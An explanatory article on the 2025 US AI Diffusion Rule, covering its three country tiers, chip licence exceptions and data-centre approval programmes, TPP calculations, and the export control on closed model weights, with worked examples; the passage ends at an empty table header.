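# The 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule: Country Tiers for Chips, Controls on Closed Model Weights, and Its Rescission

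## What was the diffusion rule, and what problem was it meant to solve?

The diffusion rule, formally titled "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", was a regulation on the export of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and AI models. The US Commerce Department issued it in January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office. It required a licence to export the most capable AI chips to any country, but eased that requirement far more for some countries and companies than for others. It was also the first US rule to control the export of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run it. The rule never operated in full. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and removed it from the regulations in November 2026.

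The rule divided the world into three groups, which commentators soon called tiers. The first tier, made up of the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, kept almost unrestricted access to chips. The third tier, made up of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, remained cut off from them. Every other country was in the second tier and faced limits on chip quantities. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's briefing for clients, points out that the second tier included Israel, Singapore and several members of NATO and the European Union. The US government believed that these countries had not yet adopted the kind of chip controls that first-tier countries had.

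### How US export control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and its main legal authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS can also control some purely commercial items, as the Washington think tank CSIS explains in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*.

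An export sends an item out of the United States. A reexport moves it from one foreign country to another, and a transfer (in-country) changes its user or use within the same foreign country. A server that goes from California to Germany, then to Brazil, then from one Brazilian firm to another may therefore need permission at every step. Items include software and technology as well as goods, so sending a controlled file abroad is also an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that a company selling computing power over the internet falls outside the EAR, because it "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

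Whether a movement needs permission depends on the item, the destination and the recipient. BIS gives each type of controlled item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). ECCN 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The diffusion rule added ECCN 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models.

An exporter has to apply for a licence, which permits a particular transaction. A licence exception lets anyone who meets its published conditions export without applying. One exception from 2023, Notified Advanced Computing, lets companies send some advanced chips to China, though not the most powerful ones made for data centres. The exporter has to notify BIS at least 25 days ahead, according to the regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws.

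When an exporter must apply for a licence, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states in advance how it will review the application. A presumption of approval means BIS grants the licence unless it finds a reason to refuse, while a presumption of denial means it refuses unless the applicant can show good reason to grant it. Case-by-case review starts with neither presumption. Changing the presumption can matter as much as changing the list of controlled items. For example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

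China belongs to Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. The list has more than twenty members, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, and Hong Kong counts as part of China. For AI chips, BIS adds Macau and also treats a firm as Chinese if the firm or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even when the firm operates in Singapore.

Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, so controls that covered only goods leaving the United States would have little effect on the chip trade. The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to foreign-made items that are the direct product of certain US technology or software, or that come from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. Gibson Dunn notes that most advanced chips still depend on some US software or technology, so most meet the test. BIS already had a rule of this kind for AI chips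 bound for certain countries. The diffusion rule extended it to chips bound for any country and added another for closed model weights that developers abroad produce on such chips. The firm doubted that BIS could enforce such broad claims of jurisdiction and thought it unclear whether foreign developers would even learn of them.

### Total processing performance and model weights

BIS measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP). In simple form:

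TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the numbers in those operations

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip of the period, can carry out about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It can do twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers, but these are half as long, so its TPP is the same. Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from scoring higher just because it works with shorter, less precise numbers.

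The government's own figures agree with this number. The White House's fact sheet on the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), described one allowance as roughly 1,700 advanced chips. The regulation set the same allowance at 26.9 million TPP, or about 15,800 TPP per chip. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which covered a later rule, relayed a similar estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s. Dividing any TPP limit by 15,800 therefore converts it to "H100-equivalents".

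TPP has the advantage that it adds up. BIS could total it across every chip in a data centre or a country, whatever the brand. It is a measure of peak arithmetic, though, and leaves out how fast a chip can fetch data from memory, which also affects how well it runs AI models. (BIS asked exporters for memory bandwidth separately when they used the Notified Advanced Computing exception.)

The strictest chip category, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. The category also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their TPP per square millimetre is high enough. These thresholds appear in the rule's preamble, where BIS explained its reasoning. 赛迪智库's *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), a Chinese translation by the think tank CCID, reproduces much of that preamble.

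The preamble also explains why BIS wanted to control weights as well as chips. A model is a long series of mathematical operations, and its weights are the numbers in those operations that are set during training. Without trained weights the model's output is meaningless, but anyone who has them and the necessary hardware can run the model without its developer. Developers usually build safeguards into their chatbots and other services, for example to block requests for help with a biological weapon, but a thief who copies the weights can bypass those services. Weights are open if the developer has published them for anyone to download, and closed otherwise. The diffusion rule controlled only the closed weights of the largest models.

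### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. In what Gibson Dunn calls a "chokepoint" strategy, it restricted exports to China in areas where the United States and its allies held a large technical lead: chips, chipmaking machines, parts for those machines, and design software. When BIS revised the controls a year later, it justified them on the grounds that advanced chips and supercomputers could help China develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, both directly and through the AI models they train (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

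The October 2023 revision simplified the definition of a controlled chip and extended the licence requirement to more countries. The requirement now covered Group D:5 and two further EAR lists of concern, Groups D:1 and D:4, except for countries that also appeared on one of two lists of close partners. Applications for Macau and D:5 faced a presumption of denial, while those for the other countries generally faced a presumption of approval. BIS also added the ownership test, so exports to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needed a licence wherever the subsidiary was.

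Outside those lists, a buyer with no such parent still needed no licence. BIS saw two gaps here.

Chips could reach Chinese users through third countries. Gibson Dunn quotes BIS as saying that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through "foreign subsidiaries in a range of uncontrolled destinations". The ownership test already formally covered such sales, but when a sale needs no licence application, only the seller checks who the buyer is, and BIS may never learn of the sale. In the preamble, as 赛迪智库 translates it, BIS expected a worldwide licence requirement to show the government where advanced chips were, who used them and for what. Chinese firms could also train models by renting time on chips in a foreign data centre, which BIS had advised involved no export to the customer. The diffusion rule addressed this indirectly, by making access to chips depend on a promise not to rent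 them out for such training.

BIS also worried about large clusters of chips in places with weak security. Before the diffusion rule, a company in Malaysia or Brazil could install any number of chips without a US licence, and so without first agreeing to any US security conditions. (BIS added both countries to its licensing list, along with three others, only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).) A large enough cluster can train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, and a thief can copy the resulting weights and send them anywhere at once. BIS argued in the preamble that storing advanced models, or the means to make them, anywhere outside the United States raised the risk of theft or diversion, even with a vetted company in an allied country. BIS said the purchases through subsidiaries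 had already happened, but it based its case on foreign clusters on a forecast of where the industry would build next.

### What BIS wanted from the rule

The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) begins with the dangers of AI models. It cites US intelligence and homeland security assessments that AI could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. As an example, it describes a model trained on chemical or biological data that gives an amateur protocols and helps troubleshoot them.

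BIS then gave two reasons against a simple ban. The full economic and social benefits of AI depended on trusted companies abroad being able to get chips and models in quantity, and American developers might need large clusters overseas to keep their lead and serve foreign customers well. BIS therefore chose to let the most advanced US model weights leave the country only under strict security, and to steer the large clusters that train such models towards places with a low risk of diversion or misuse. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release of 13 January, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), foreign entities would receive access to both in exchange for accepting safety and security measures.

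Some of the stated aims went beyond keeping chips from China. In the same release, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the rule "ensures frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries". The White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails". These aims help explain why the rule limited chips for countries such as Portugal, a member of both NATO and the European Union. BIS argued that country limits would reduce diversion and push companies to seek vetted status. But it also wrote in the preamble that second-tier users could still develop any model short of the frontier under the limits, which implies that frontier training should happen elsewhere.

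BIS called the new controls a logical extension of the old ones. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* described a much sharper break, from "a simple line drawn around China" and a few other countries to terms for importers everywhere. The legal instruments were familiar, but the concern had changed. The earlier controls rested on the judgment that even a small number of chips could help a hostile military, while the diffusion rule addressed very large numbers of chips held by almost anyone.

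The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule as an interim final rule, which lets an agency put a regulation into force before taking public comments. It took effect on 13 January 2025 and appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 15 January. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and until 15 January 2026 to meet certain security requirements for facilities that store controlled weights. In 2023 BIS had justified acting quickly on the first chip controls by warning that a six-month delay would let Chinese buyers stockpile. This time it accepted a four-month delay so that companies could study the rule and comment on it. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) shows one safeguard against a rush of orders, which was to count shipments towards each country's limit from 1 January 2025.

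Donald Trump's administration announced on 13 May, two days before the compliance date, that it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025) recorded. The formal rescission took effect on 19 November 2026 and, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), removed both the worldwide chip licence and the control on weights.

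### A supplier-led regime

The diffusion rule is an example of a supplier-led regime, in which the states that produce a technology set the terms on which others may obtain it, without a treaty that binds the recipients. Recipients accept the terms because they want the technology and have no equally good source. Gibson Dunn describes the rule as using the lead of US and allied firms in computing power as "a point of leverage" to make developers work inside an ecosystem that the United States and a handful of other countries monitor. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025), a commentary from the day of the release, likewise describes the rule as an attempt to set the export and security terms for the coming AI market.

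Recipient countries had limited influence over the rule. The White House cited ten months of contacts with companies, members of Congress and foreign allies. A second-tier government could double its country's chip limit by signing an arrangement to align its export control, clean energy and technology security policies with those of the United States, but the limits applied whether or not it signed. The rule did not require other suppliers' agreement either, because the foreign direct product rule let BIS set terms for chips from Taiwanese factories without any new law in Taiwan.

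## How many chips could each country and company get?

The diffusion rule required a licence to send an advanced AI chip anywhere in the world, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not intend most buyers to apply for one. It created several licence exceptions and expanded a programme that approved data centre companies in advance. The number of chips a buyer could get depended on which of these routes it qualified for. According to BIS's FAQ page, companies could use the exceptions as soon as the rule was published, four months before they had to comply with the licence requirement.

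The worldwide licence requirement covered chips in the strictest category, ECCN 3A090.a, and the computers that contain them. Less powerful chips in 3A090.b stayed under the earlier rules, which required a licence only for certain countries of concern. BIS also kept an exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), for chips not designed or marketed for data centres. A buyer outside the third tier could import any number of these without notifying BIS. The limits in this section therefore apply to data centre chips such as the H100.

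### The three tiers and the headquarters test

BIS listed the first tier in Supplement No. 5 to Part 740 of the EAR. It consisted of Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. CSIS sorts the 18 foreign members into US intelligence partners, Western European allies and countries that matter to the chip industry. The tier left out some NATO members, including Greece, Portugal, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Several excluded governments objected, and their complaints contributed to the rule's rescission.

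The third tier was Macau plus Country Group D:5. BIS did not name the D:5 countries in the rule, and law firms' lists differ slightly. Perkins Coie's briefing, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, leaves out Burma and Cyprus, while Gibson Dunn's list includes both but leaves out Nicaragua.

The second tier had no list and covered every country not in another tier. It grouped India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Poland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates with Yemen.

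BIS considered where the chip was going, where the buyer was headquartered, and where the buyer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, was headquartered. A company counted as a first-tier buyer for chips only if all three places were in the first tier. India was outside the first tier, so neither an Indian company's subsidiary in Germany nor a German company's data centre in India qualified. Having any one of the three in a third-tier country was enough to exclude a buyer.

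The regulation was less clear about licence applications from companies operating in two tiers. In the text that AGORA reproduces, BIS promised a presumption of approval to any buyer headquartered in the first tier. It also applied the country limits to exports "to or within" second-tier countries, and did not exempt first-tier companies there. Both provisions would have covered a French bank that wanted H100s for its Warsaw office. They would have conflicted only once Poland reached its limit, when the first favoured approval and the second refusal.

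### License Exception AIA: no limit for the first tier

The main exception for first-tier buyers was License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), which set no limit on quantity. A Japanese company could use it to buy a million chips for its data centres in Japan or elsewhere in the first tier without applying to BIS.

AIA came with conditions, although the White House described it as "no restrictions". The exporter had to tell the buyer how BIS classified the chips and get a one-time signed certificate from the buyer. In it, the buyer promised not to pass the chips on to a company outside the first tier without BIS's permission, and not to rent them to such a company for training a model whose weights fell under the new ECCN 4E091. Exporters had to send BIS these certificates only for buyers whose purchases reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. BIS would have known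 who the largest first-tier buyers were, even though it did not limit how much they could buy.

BIS narrowed AIA almost immediately with a second rule, published on 16 January 2025. For some types of chip, this rule limited the exception to chips from designers that BIS had approved or that met set criteria. The reason, according to Perkins Coie, is that a factory making chips to another company's design relies on that company to report their classification accurately, so a dishonest designer could use the factory to obtain controlled chips.

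### License Exception LPP: about 1,700 chips a year per buyer

License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP) covered small purchases, mainly for the second tier. It let each buyer outside the third tier receive up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, per calendar year without a licence. CSIS puts the cost of 50,000 H100s at roughly $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each, so a full year's allowance was worth more than $40 million. The White House said the overwhelming majority of chip orders fell below this level, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations.

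BIS tried to stop buyers from claiming the allowance more than once. It defined the buyer as the ultimate parent that owned the chips, so a company could not claim 1,700 chips for each of its subsidiaries. It also counted shipments from all sellers toward the same allowance. Before the first shipment, the buyer had to certify that it had not already used its allowance for the year, and the exporter had to send BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days of shipping. The exporter had to notify BIS in advance of a shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s.

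The LPP exception covered only chips that went directly to the buyer. Perkins Coie read this as ruling out sales through distributors, which could have hindered universities and smaller companies that do not buy from manufacturers. The exception also excluded transfers within a country, so a Polish company could not use it to buy H100s from another Polish company.

Chips bought under LPP did not count towards the country limit, and the allowance renewed every January. A buyer that used it in full in 2025, 2026 and 2027 could build up about 5,100 H100s without applying for a licence.

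### Ordinary licences: about 50,000 chips per country

A second-tier buyer that wanted more than its LPP allowance could apply for an ordinary licence. BIS would review applications under a presumption of approval until the chips licensed for that country reached 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. For comparison, GPT-4 was trained on roughly 25,000 older, slower A100 chips, according to CSIS.

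The limit of 50,000 covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027, so a country that used its full allocation in 2025 would have had nothing left for the next two years. BIS published a dashboard showing how much of each country's allocation it had licensed. It planned to review the amounts for later years annually with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy.

Once a country reached its limit, BIS would apply a "policy of denial". Gibson Dunn described this as a presumption of denial, but Perkins Coie read the regulation more strictly, to mean that BIS would refuse every application above the limit.

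All second-tier countries had the same limit, so India could license only as many chips as Poland, despite having nearly forty times the population. Within a country, companies would get chips in the order they obtained licences, so an early buyer could take most of the allocation. To guard against companies reserving chips they had no firm plan to buy, BIS required a purchase order or contract with each application, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes. BIS would generally license no more than the amount ordered.

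A second-tier government could raise its country's limit by up to 100%, to about 100,000 H100s, by giving the United States the policy assurances it wanted. BIS created a list for these countries in paragraph (b) of Supplement No. 5. The list was empty when BIS published the rule, so every second-tier country started with the lower limit.

The new system was looser than the old one for some countries. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had needed a licence for any advanced chip since 2023. CSIS points out that they could now buy small quantities under the LPP exception without a licence. For buyers in countries such as Poland, who had needed no licence before, the same provisions were a new restriction.

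CSIS also argues that the limits would have shrunk as chips improved. By its calculation, 790 million TPP would allow 50,000 H100s, but only about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or 13,200 of its GB300s. The country's total computing power would have stayed the same, because each newer chip does more arithmetic. However, the limit would have shrunk relative to the largest clusters in the first tier, where companies could keep adding newer chips without limit.

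### License Exception ACM: chips on their way to a customer

A worldwide licence requirement could also have disrupted chip production. A company may design a chip in California, have it made in Taiwan and send it to Malaysia for packaging, and each step can involve exporting controlled items. BIS wrote License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) to keep this work going.

The ACM exception let companies send chips and related technology to private firms outside the third tier for development, production or storage. Gibson Dunn notes that it did not cover exports for training an AI model. It also excluded firms that a foreign government owned or controlled, and the finished chips had to go to customers outside the third tier. Companies using the exception had to keep a count of controlled items entering and leaving each facility and update it at least every six months. According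 to Perkins Coie, shipments under ACM did not count towards country limits. A warehouse in Malaysia could therefore hold thousands of H100s without using up Malaysia's allocation, as long as nobody used them there.

### Approved data centre companies

LPP and ordinary licences together could not supply a large commercial data centre for long. BIS relied instead on its validated end user (VEU) programme, in which it vets a company once and then lets sellers ship to it without individual licences. The programme already existed for approved companies in China and India, and in October 2024 BIS added a version for data centres. At first this version mattered mainly in the countries on BIS's lists of concern, because buyers elsewhere did not need a licence. Once the diffusion rule required licences everywhere, VEU status became valuable in every second-tier country.

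The diffusion rule split the data centre programme into universal (UVEU) and national (NVEU) approval, which differed in who could apply and how many chips they could install. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, a law firm briefing, attributes the split to the fact that different companies may own a data centre, own the chips in it and run it. But BIS dealt with that problem separately, by making the owner of the chips apply and requiring any separate operator to hold approval too.

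Both kinds of approval required extensive security measures, including protection against the theft of chips and model weights. Approved companies could use the chips only at their own authorised sites and had to report their holdings to BIS twice a year. Unsuccessful applicants could still apply for ordinary licences.

#### Universal approval: a share of the company's total

Companies could apply for UVEU status if they or their ultimate parent were headquartered in a first-tier country. A single approval let a company build data centres in any first- or second-tier country. BIS aimed to decide on complete applications within 30 days. An approved company had to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new site.

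BIS set no maximum number of chips for a UVEU. It limited where the company could put them, as shares of the total TPP owned by the company with its parents and subsidiaries:

- at most 25% outside the first tier;
- at most 7% in any one country outside the first tier;
- for US companies, at most 50% outside the United States.

Gibson Dunn says that requiring a company to keep its computing power in certain places had no precedent in the EAR. Because the limits were percentages, a company could increase its allowance abroad by building more computing power at home.

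#### National approval: a rising limit per company and country

NVEU status let a company install a fixed amount of computing power in one country, and the company needed a separate approval for each further country. BIS raised the limit every quarter until the start of 2027:

| Period | Limit per company and country (million TPP) | Approximate H100s |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
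| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all quarters | 5,064 | 320,000 |

Each figure in the table is the most chips a company could have installed in total under the programme at that time. Chips that broke down or that the company sold did not count. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS chose amounts that would keep each company about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size needed to train the most advanced models. The rising schedule thus depended on a forecast of how fast frontier clusters would grow.

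An NVEU's chips did not count towards the country limit. BIS's FAQ page gives the example of a "company ABC" that first buys chips under ordinary licences, and those chips count towards the limit. When it becomes an NVEU, it no longer needs licences and receives its own allocation in the country, separate from the one other buyers share.

This approval was hard to obtain, even though the quantities were generous. CSIS says an applicant had to convince four federal departments and show that it had ended its dependence on certain Chinese equipment. Many second-tier companies had installed Chinese networking equipment because it was cheap. BIS gave a 30-day target for UVEUs, but the paragraph on NVEU applications had no such target.

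Applicants may also have needed their government's help. In one part of the regulation, BIS wrote that it "may" seek assurances from the host government before granting NVEU status. In another, it made second-tier companies eligible only if their government had an arrangement with the United States. On the stricter reading, a company in a country without such an arrangement could not become an NVEU, however secure its data centre.

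### Example 1: a US cloud company with one million H100s

Suppose a US cloud company with UVEU status owned computing power equal to one million H100s. It would have to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could place up to 250,000 in second-tier countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one country. It would need at least four second-tier countries to place the full 250,000, because three could take only 210,000. It could put the remaining 250,000 in other first-tier countries, such as Japan or Germany, or keep them in the United States.

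The 70,000 chips that this company could install in Malaysia exceed the 50,000 that all of Malaysia's ordinary licence applicants could share over three years. To have 100,000 H100s in Malaysia, the company would need about 1.43 million worldwide, of which 100,000 is 7%. It would have to add almost 400,000 chips elsewhere as well as the extra 30,000 in Malaysia, and at least half of its new total would have to be in the United States.

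UVEU status was worth much less to a small company. A French cloud provider with 20,000 H100s could place only 1,400 of them in Malaysia. It might have done better as an NVEU, which could place up to 100,000 there by the end of 2025, but it is unclear whether the company could choose that status. According to BIS's FAQ page, companies from every country outside the third tier could apply to be NVEUs, "with certain limitations", but Morrison Foerster describes the programme as one for companies that were not eligible for UVEU status.

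### Example 2: a local company in Poland

A Polish company that wanted to build its own data centre could use LPP for a first cluster of 1,500 H100s. It would sign the certificate, buy directly from a seller abroad and receive the chips without waiting for a licence. It could add another 1,700 the next year.

If the company wanted 20,000 H100s at once, it would need an ordinary licence for 316 million TPP, or 40% of Poland's allocation. BIS would presumably approve the order if it came early. But if other Polish buyers already had licences for 35,000 chips, only 15,000 would remain, and BIS would refuse the other 5,000. The company's chances would therefore depend on its competitors' purchases as well as its own record.

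NVEU status would remove that dependence. The company could install up to 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 and 320,000 in 2027, more than six times the limit for all licensed buyers in Poland. It would have to meet the full security requirements, give BIS a list of its customers and possibly wait for the Polish government to reach an arrangement with the United States. The company might reasonably prefer a licence for an order of 20,000 chips while Poland's allocation lasted, but NVEU status was the only way it could itself obtain enough chips for a data centre that it expected to expand every year.

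The calculation and its numbers were the same for a company in India. But India's allocation would probably have run out sooner because more companies there were planning large data centres, so an Indian company would have had a stronger reason to seek NVEU status early.

### Why the country limit understates second-tier access

The table below shows what each tier could get by each route. Quantities are in H100-equivalents.

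| Route | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main route for data centre chips | No limit under AIA | Licences for about 50,000 per country over 2025–2027, or up to 100,000 with government assurances | Presumption of denial |
| Small purchases (LPP) | About 1,700 per buyer per year, though rarely needed | About 1,700 per buyer per year | None |
| Chips for development, production or storage (ACM) | Private firms, no limit | Private firms, no limit | None |
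| Company with NVEU status | Not needed, as AIA already had no limit | 40,000 in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027, per company and country | None |
| First-tier company with UVEU status | No limit, but US firms had to keep half in the United States | Up to 7% of the company's total per country and 25% overall | None |
| Chips not meant for data centres | No limit under ACA | No limit under ACA | Some chips, after notice to BIS |

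The limit of 50,000 chips per country applied only to ordinary licences. Suppose Poland had used all 50,000 by 2027. If ten Polish organisations had also used LPP in full every year, they would own another 51,000. One Polish NVEU could have 320,000, and two US cloud companies like the one in the first example could have 140,000 between them. The total would be 561,000, more than eleven times the country limit. Thirty LPP buyers could together match the country limit in a single year.

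These are legal maximums, and most second-tier countries would have received far fewer chips. A country that had no company able to qualify as an NVEU and did not attract foreign cloud companies would have depended on licences and LPP. The country limit was therefore a fair guide to access for a small, poor country, but not for countries like Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, where large companies wanted to build.

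Companies could also use chips outside their own country. A Polish company could rent H100s in a German data centre, and the rule did not count them towards any Polish limit. The AIA certificate only required the German owner to promise not to rent them to outsiders for training models covered by ECCN 4E091. BIS expressly let approved data centre companies keep selling access to finished models and renting out chips to run them. For most business uses of AI, second-tier customers could buy as much computing power as the cloud companies would sell them.

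The country limit mattered most for ownership. A second-tier company could own a few thousand chips without a licence and a share of its country's 50,000 with one, but it needed BIS's approval as an NVEU to own more. US cloud companies could expand in the same country under UVEU status, which CSIS expected them to obtain more easily because they already met many of the requirements. CSIS concludes that the rule would have made US cloud companies the default source of advanced computing power in the second tier. Customers there could have used many chips, but companies under US jurisdiction would have owned most of them.

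## Which model weights were controlled, and who could receive them?

The diffusion rule treated owning an AI model separately from using one, as it did with chips. Customers in most countries could use the most advanced closed models, but far fewer companies could hold a copy of the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the weights through a new entry on its control list, ECCN 4E091.

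ECCN 4E091 covered the weights, or "parameters", of any closed AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS expected the vast majority of AI technology to fall outside this control.

### Counting the operations

The count covered the main training run and any later training, such as fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further for a particular purpose. It excluded the work of collecting and selecting the training data. BIS showed the arithmetic for a single layer of a network, which connects a number of inputs to a number of outputs and has one weight for each connection. If the layer has N weights, processing one piece of data takes 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N. For D pieces of data:

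training operations = 6 × N × D

For a language model, D is the number of tokens (words and parts of words) in the training text. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models when BIS issued the rule, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38% of the threshold. BIS wrote that it knew of no open model above 10^26.

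If a developer achieves 40% of an H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers, 30,000 H100s would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in a little over three months. A company with only the 1,700 chips allowed under one year's small-purchase allowance would need almost five years. The 50,000 chips that a second-tier country could license would take about two months if one company had them all in a single cluster.

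Developers often train a new model partly on text written by an older one. A company could have kept a new model below the threshold by relying heavily on text from a large older model. To prevent this, BIS set a further counting rule. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from one other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the new model's total. If the older model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train the older model too.

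Suppose a company spent 3 × 10^25 operations on a new model, and a fifth of that training used unpublished text from a closed model. The closed model had taken 8 × 10^25 operations to train and another 10^24 to generate the text. The new model's total would be 1.11 × 10^26, above the threshold. If the older model had been open, the total would have been only 3.1 × 10^25.

### The moving threshold

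BIS reasoned that a hostile buyer would have no incentive to divert a closed model if anyone could download a better one. It therefore exempted any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model. Matching meant equal capability on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. The calculation assumed that the developer would use the most efficient published training methods.

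The threshold was in effect 10^26 training operations or the number needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. The table uses invented figures to show how the threshold would have moved. Closed model A took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and closed model B took 5 × 10^26.

| Event | Operations needed to match the best open model | Threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
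| Starting point | 4 × 10^25 | 10^26 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A developer publishes a much stronger model | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | Free | Controlled |
| Researchers publish a method that would match it with 10^26 | Still counted as 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | Free | Controlled |
| A developer publishes a stronger model again | 6 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | Free | Free |

To give exporters certainty, BIS added that the number of operations needed "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", which the third row reflects. Once an open model had exempted a closed one from control, a more efficient training method could not bring the closed model back under control.

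In the preamble, BIS described this exemption as covering closed models that were "less powerful" than the best open one, but the regulation compared the number of operations used to train them. A closed model trained with fewer operations would have been exempt even if its developer's better private methods made it outperform the open model, and BIS itself believed that closed developers had such methods. A closed model trained with more operations would have stayed under control even if it performed worse because its developer had wasted computing power.

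A developer could apply the test to its own model, relying on guidance from BIS or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. It could also ask BIS to classify the model. The exemption would have been hard to use without up-to-date guidance, because a developer that misjudged its model risked exporting it without a required licence.

### Published weights and models built on them

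The EAR generally do not control published information, and BIS applied the same principle to published weights. BIS also argued that open weights let small research groups study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and let small companies build products, such as translation software, that the large developers lack the expertise to make. It judged that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now", partly because the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones.

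Under the rule, a US developer needed a licence to send its closed weights to one bank headquartered in Lisbon, but needed none to publish them for the whole world, including China. BIS stated that its conditions for approved data centres, which ETO AGORA reproduces, did not prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". BIS justified controlling closed weights by the danger that a terrorist group could keep a stolen model permanently. That danger would be at least as great for an equally capable open model, but BIS said that none yet existed and that the government would keep monitoring the risks.

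If a company trained an open model further and kept the result private, BIS left the new model uncontrolled as long as the extra training stayed within an allowance. In the control text, the allowance was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations defined in the note on the moving threshold, whichever was higher. The preamble gave the fixed figure as 2 × 10^25. The control text probably has the intended number, because 2.5 × 10^25 is exactly 25% of 10^26.

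For example, a company that privately added 7 × 10^25 operations of training to Llama 3.1 405B would have had a controlled model, because the total would have been about 1.1 × 10^26 and the extra training would have exceeded the allowance. A company that added only 2 × 10^25 would have stayed well below the 10^26 threshold and would not have needed the allowance. The allowance mattered mainly for future open models close to or above the threshold.

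### Who could receive the weights

An exporter needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country. BIS would presume denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside the first tier. BIS justified this strictness by arguing that after a single failure, it would be difficult to stop copies from spreading.

BIS described this policy inconsistently. In one passage of the preamble, it said it would apply a presumption of denial to every application, and in another, a presumption of approval for first-tier destinations. Gibson Dunn summarises the policy as approval for the first tier and denial for everyone else, which fits the regulation best.

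Companies from second-tier countries had none of the alternatives for weights that they had for chips. BIS offered no small allowance or country quota for weights, and policy assurances from the companies' governments would not have changed the presumption of denial.

First-tier companies could receive weights without a licence under AIA, the exception they also used for chips and the only one available for ECCN 4E091. They could receive the weights anywhere outside the third tier, as long as they stored them in a facility that met BIS's security standards. The facility did not have to belong to an approved data centre company.

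| Recipient's headquarters | Where the weights would go | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
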